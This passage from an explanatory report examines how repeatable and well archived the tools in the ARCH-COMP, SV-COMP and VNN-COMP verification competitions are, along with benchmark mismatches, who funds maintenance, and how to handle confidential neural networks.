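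ARCH-COMP's organizers judged all 11 entries in 2026 repeatable. This isn't comparable to the 40% in Muttakin and colleagues' study, because developers in the competition could keep trying until their tool worked. It also doesn't cover four of the seven categories, in which no tool took part in the repeatability check. It does show that developers can package this kind of software well enough to run on someone else's machine if a competition gives them a reason to.

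*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for neural network controllers. Four tools were tried on the same 12 benchmarks, with the same hardware as in 2025, so changes in running time must come mostly from the software. JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum task fell from 40 minutes to 14. Its developers had rewritten some of its libraries, partly because updates to the Julia language had made the old code much slower. A user who ran the old version with a new Julia compiler could have got much slower times than the published ones.

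A repeatable run may still solve a different problem from the one the benchmark specifies. In most of these tasks the controller acts at fixed intervals, but the tool immrax treats it as acting continuously, which changed some verdicts. CORA's results list the cart-pole balancing task as verified, with an asterisk. CORA proved it only after shrinking each of the four ranges of starting values to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. These mismatches arise partly because the category has no counterpart to VNN-LIB and describes its specifications in a plain text file. Sasaki and colleagues suggest creating a standard format.

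### SV-COMP's archived tools

SV-COMP has the most complete archive of the three competitions. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, by Beyer and Strejček, reports that every team in 2026 had to upload its tool to Zenodo, and that the organizers downloaded the tools from there. The organizers also archived the tasks, results and proof witnesses on Zenodo. They ran the tools with BenchExec, which measures and limits each run's processor time and memory. Each verifier got 15 minutes of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four processing units per task.

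The archive makes it possible to keep testing tools whose developers have left. About 30 of the 74 verifiers in 2026 no longer had a team supporting them. The organizers still ran them but didn't rank them. These were probably the old tools that were easiest to keep running, so they don't show that every archived verifier will run. But they give new developers older tools to compare theirs with, whereas VNN-COMP normally evaluates only the tools that teams enter that year.

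SV-COMP also requires a tool's license to allow anybody to reproduce and evaluate the results, though the tool need not be open source. A license only for academic research, like the free one for the neural network verifier PyRAT, would probably not be enough.

### Who pays for maintenance

Holzinger and Ladner point out that researchers have little incentive to maintain code once a conference has accepted their paper. If nobody develops the code further, even its authors may eventually be unable to repeat their results.

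The infrastructure depends on research grants, universities and a few people. The German Research Foundation supported the work on ARCH-COMP's repeatability evaluation. Tobias Ladner built the evaluation's server while also helping to organize VNN-COMP and develop CORA. SV-COMP uses a cluster of 168 machines at LMU Munich, and a broken network switch disabled about a third of them during the 2026 evaluation. Huawei sponsored €5,000 in prizes for the three best verifiers in one SV-COMP category, but this money does not directly pay anyone to keep old verifiers running.

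Documenting an artifact fully is part of the remedy and takes little work. In Muttakin and colleagues' sample, 86% of the artifacts with complete documentation ran, whereas none of those without any did. Documentation counted as complete if it included a description of the project, the system requirements, installation steps, commands, and a way to check the results. Careful authors probably also write better code, so documentation may not explain the whole difference. Long-term upkeep takes more work, because somebody has to respond each time a compiler, driver or license changes. An archived container postpones this work but doesn't eliminate it.

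### Confidential networks

Publishing a network can also expose a company's trade secrets. SV-COMP accepts a task only if its license lets others modify, redistribute, reverse engineer and commercially use the program. A company that has spent years collecting training data may not want to publish a network on such terms. Some companies do publish networks, as Collins did for VNN-COMP, but requiring publication everywhere would exclude many industrial networks from research.

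As a compromise, CAV lets authors leave out confidential cases, and its reviewers treat any artifact that isn't public as confidential. A company could similarly give an independent laboratory access to its network and publish only the query, the verdict and a hash of the network file, so that it couldn't secretly replace the file later. Checking a proof certificate would still require access, because the checker has to read the network's weights. Publishing a similar network instead would help outsiders test the verifier but would not support the claim about the original.

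Fewer people can find mistakes when networks and code are kept secret. Zhou and colleagues found the average pooling bug because they could run several verifiers on their own networks. This is a strong reason to publish the network and the code with research papers, since other scientists are expected to build on the results. Confidential review may be enough for a regulator that trusts the laboratory, but other researchers would have to accept the verdict without being able to check it.
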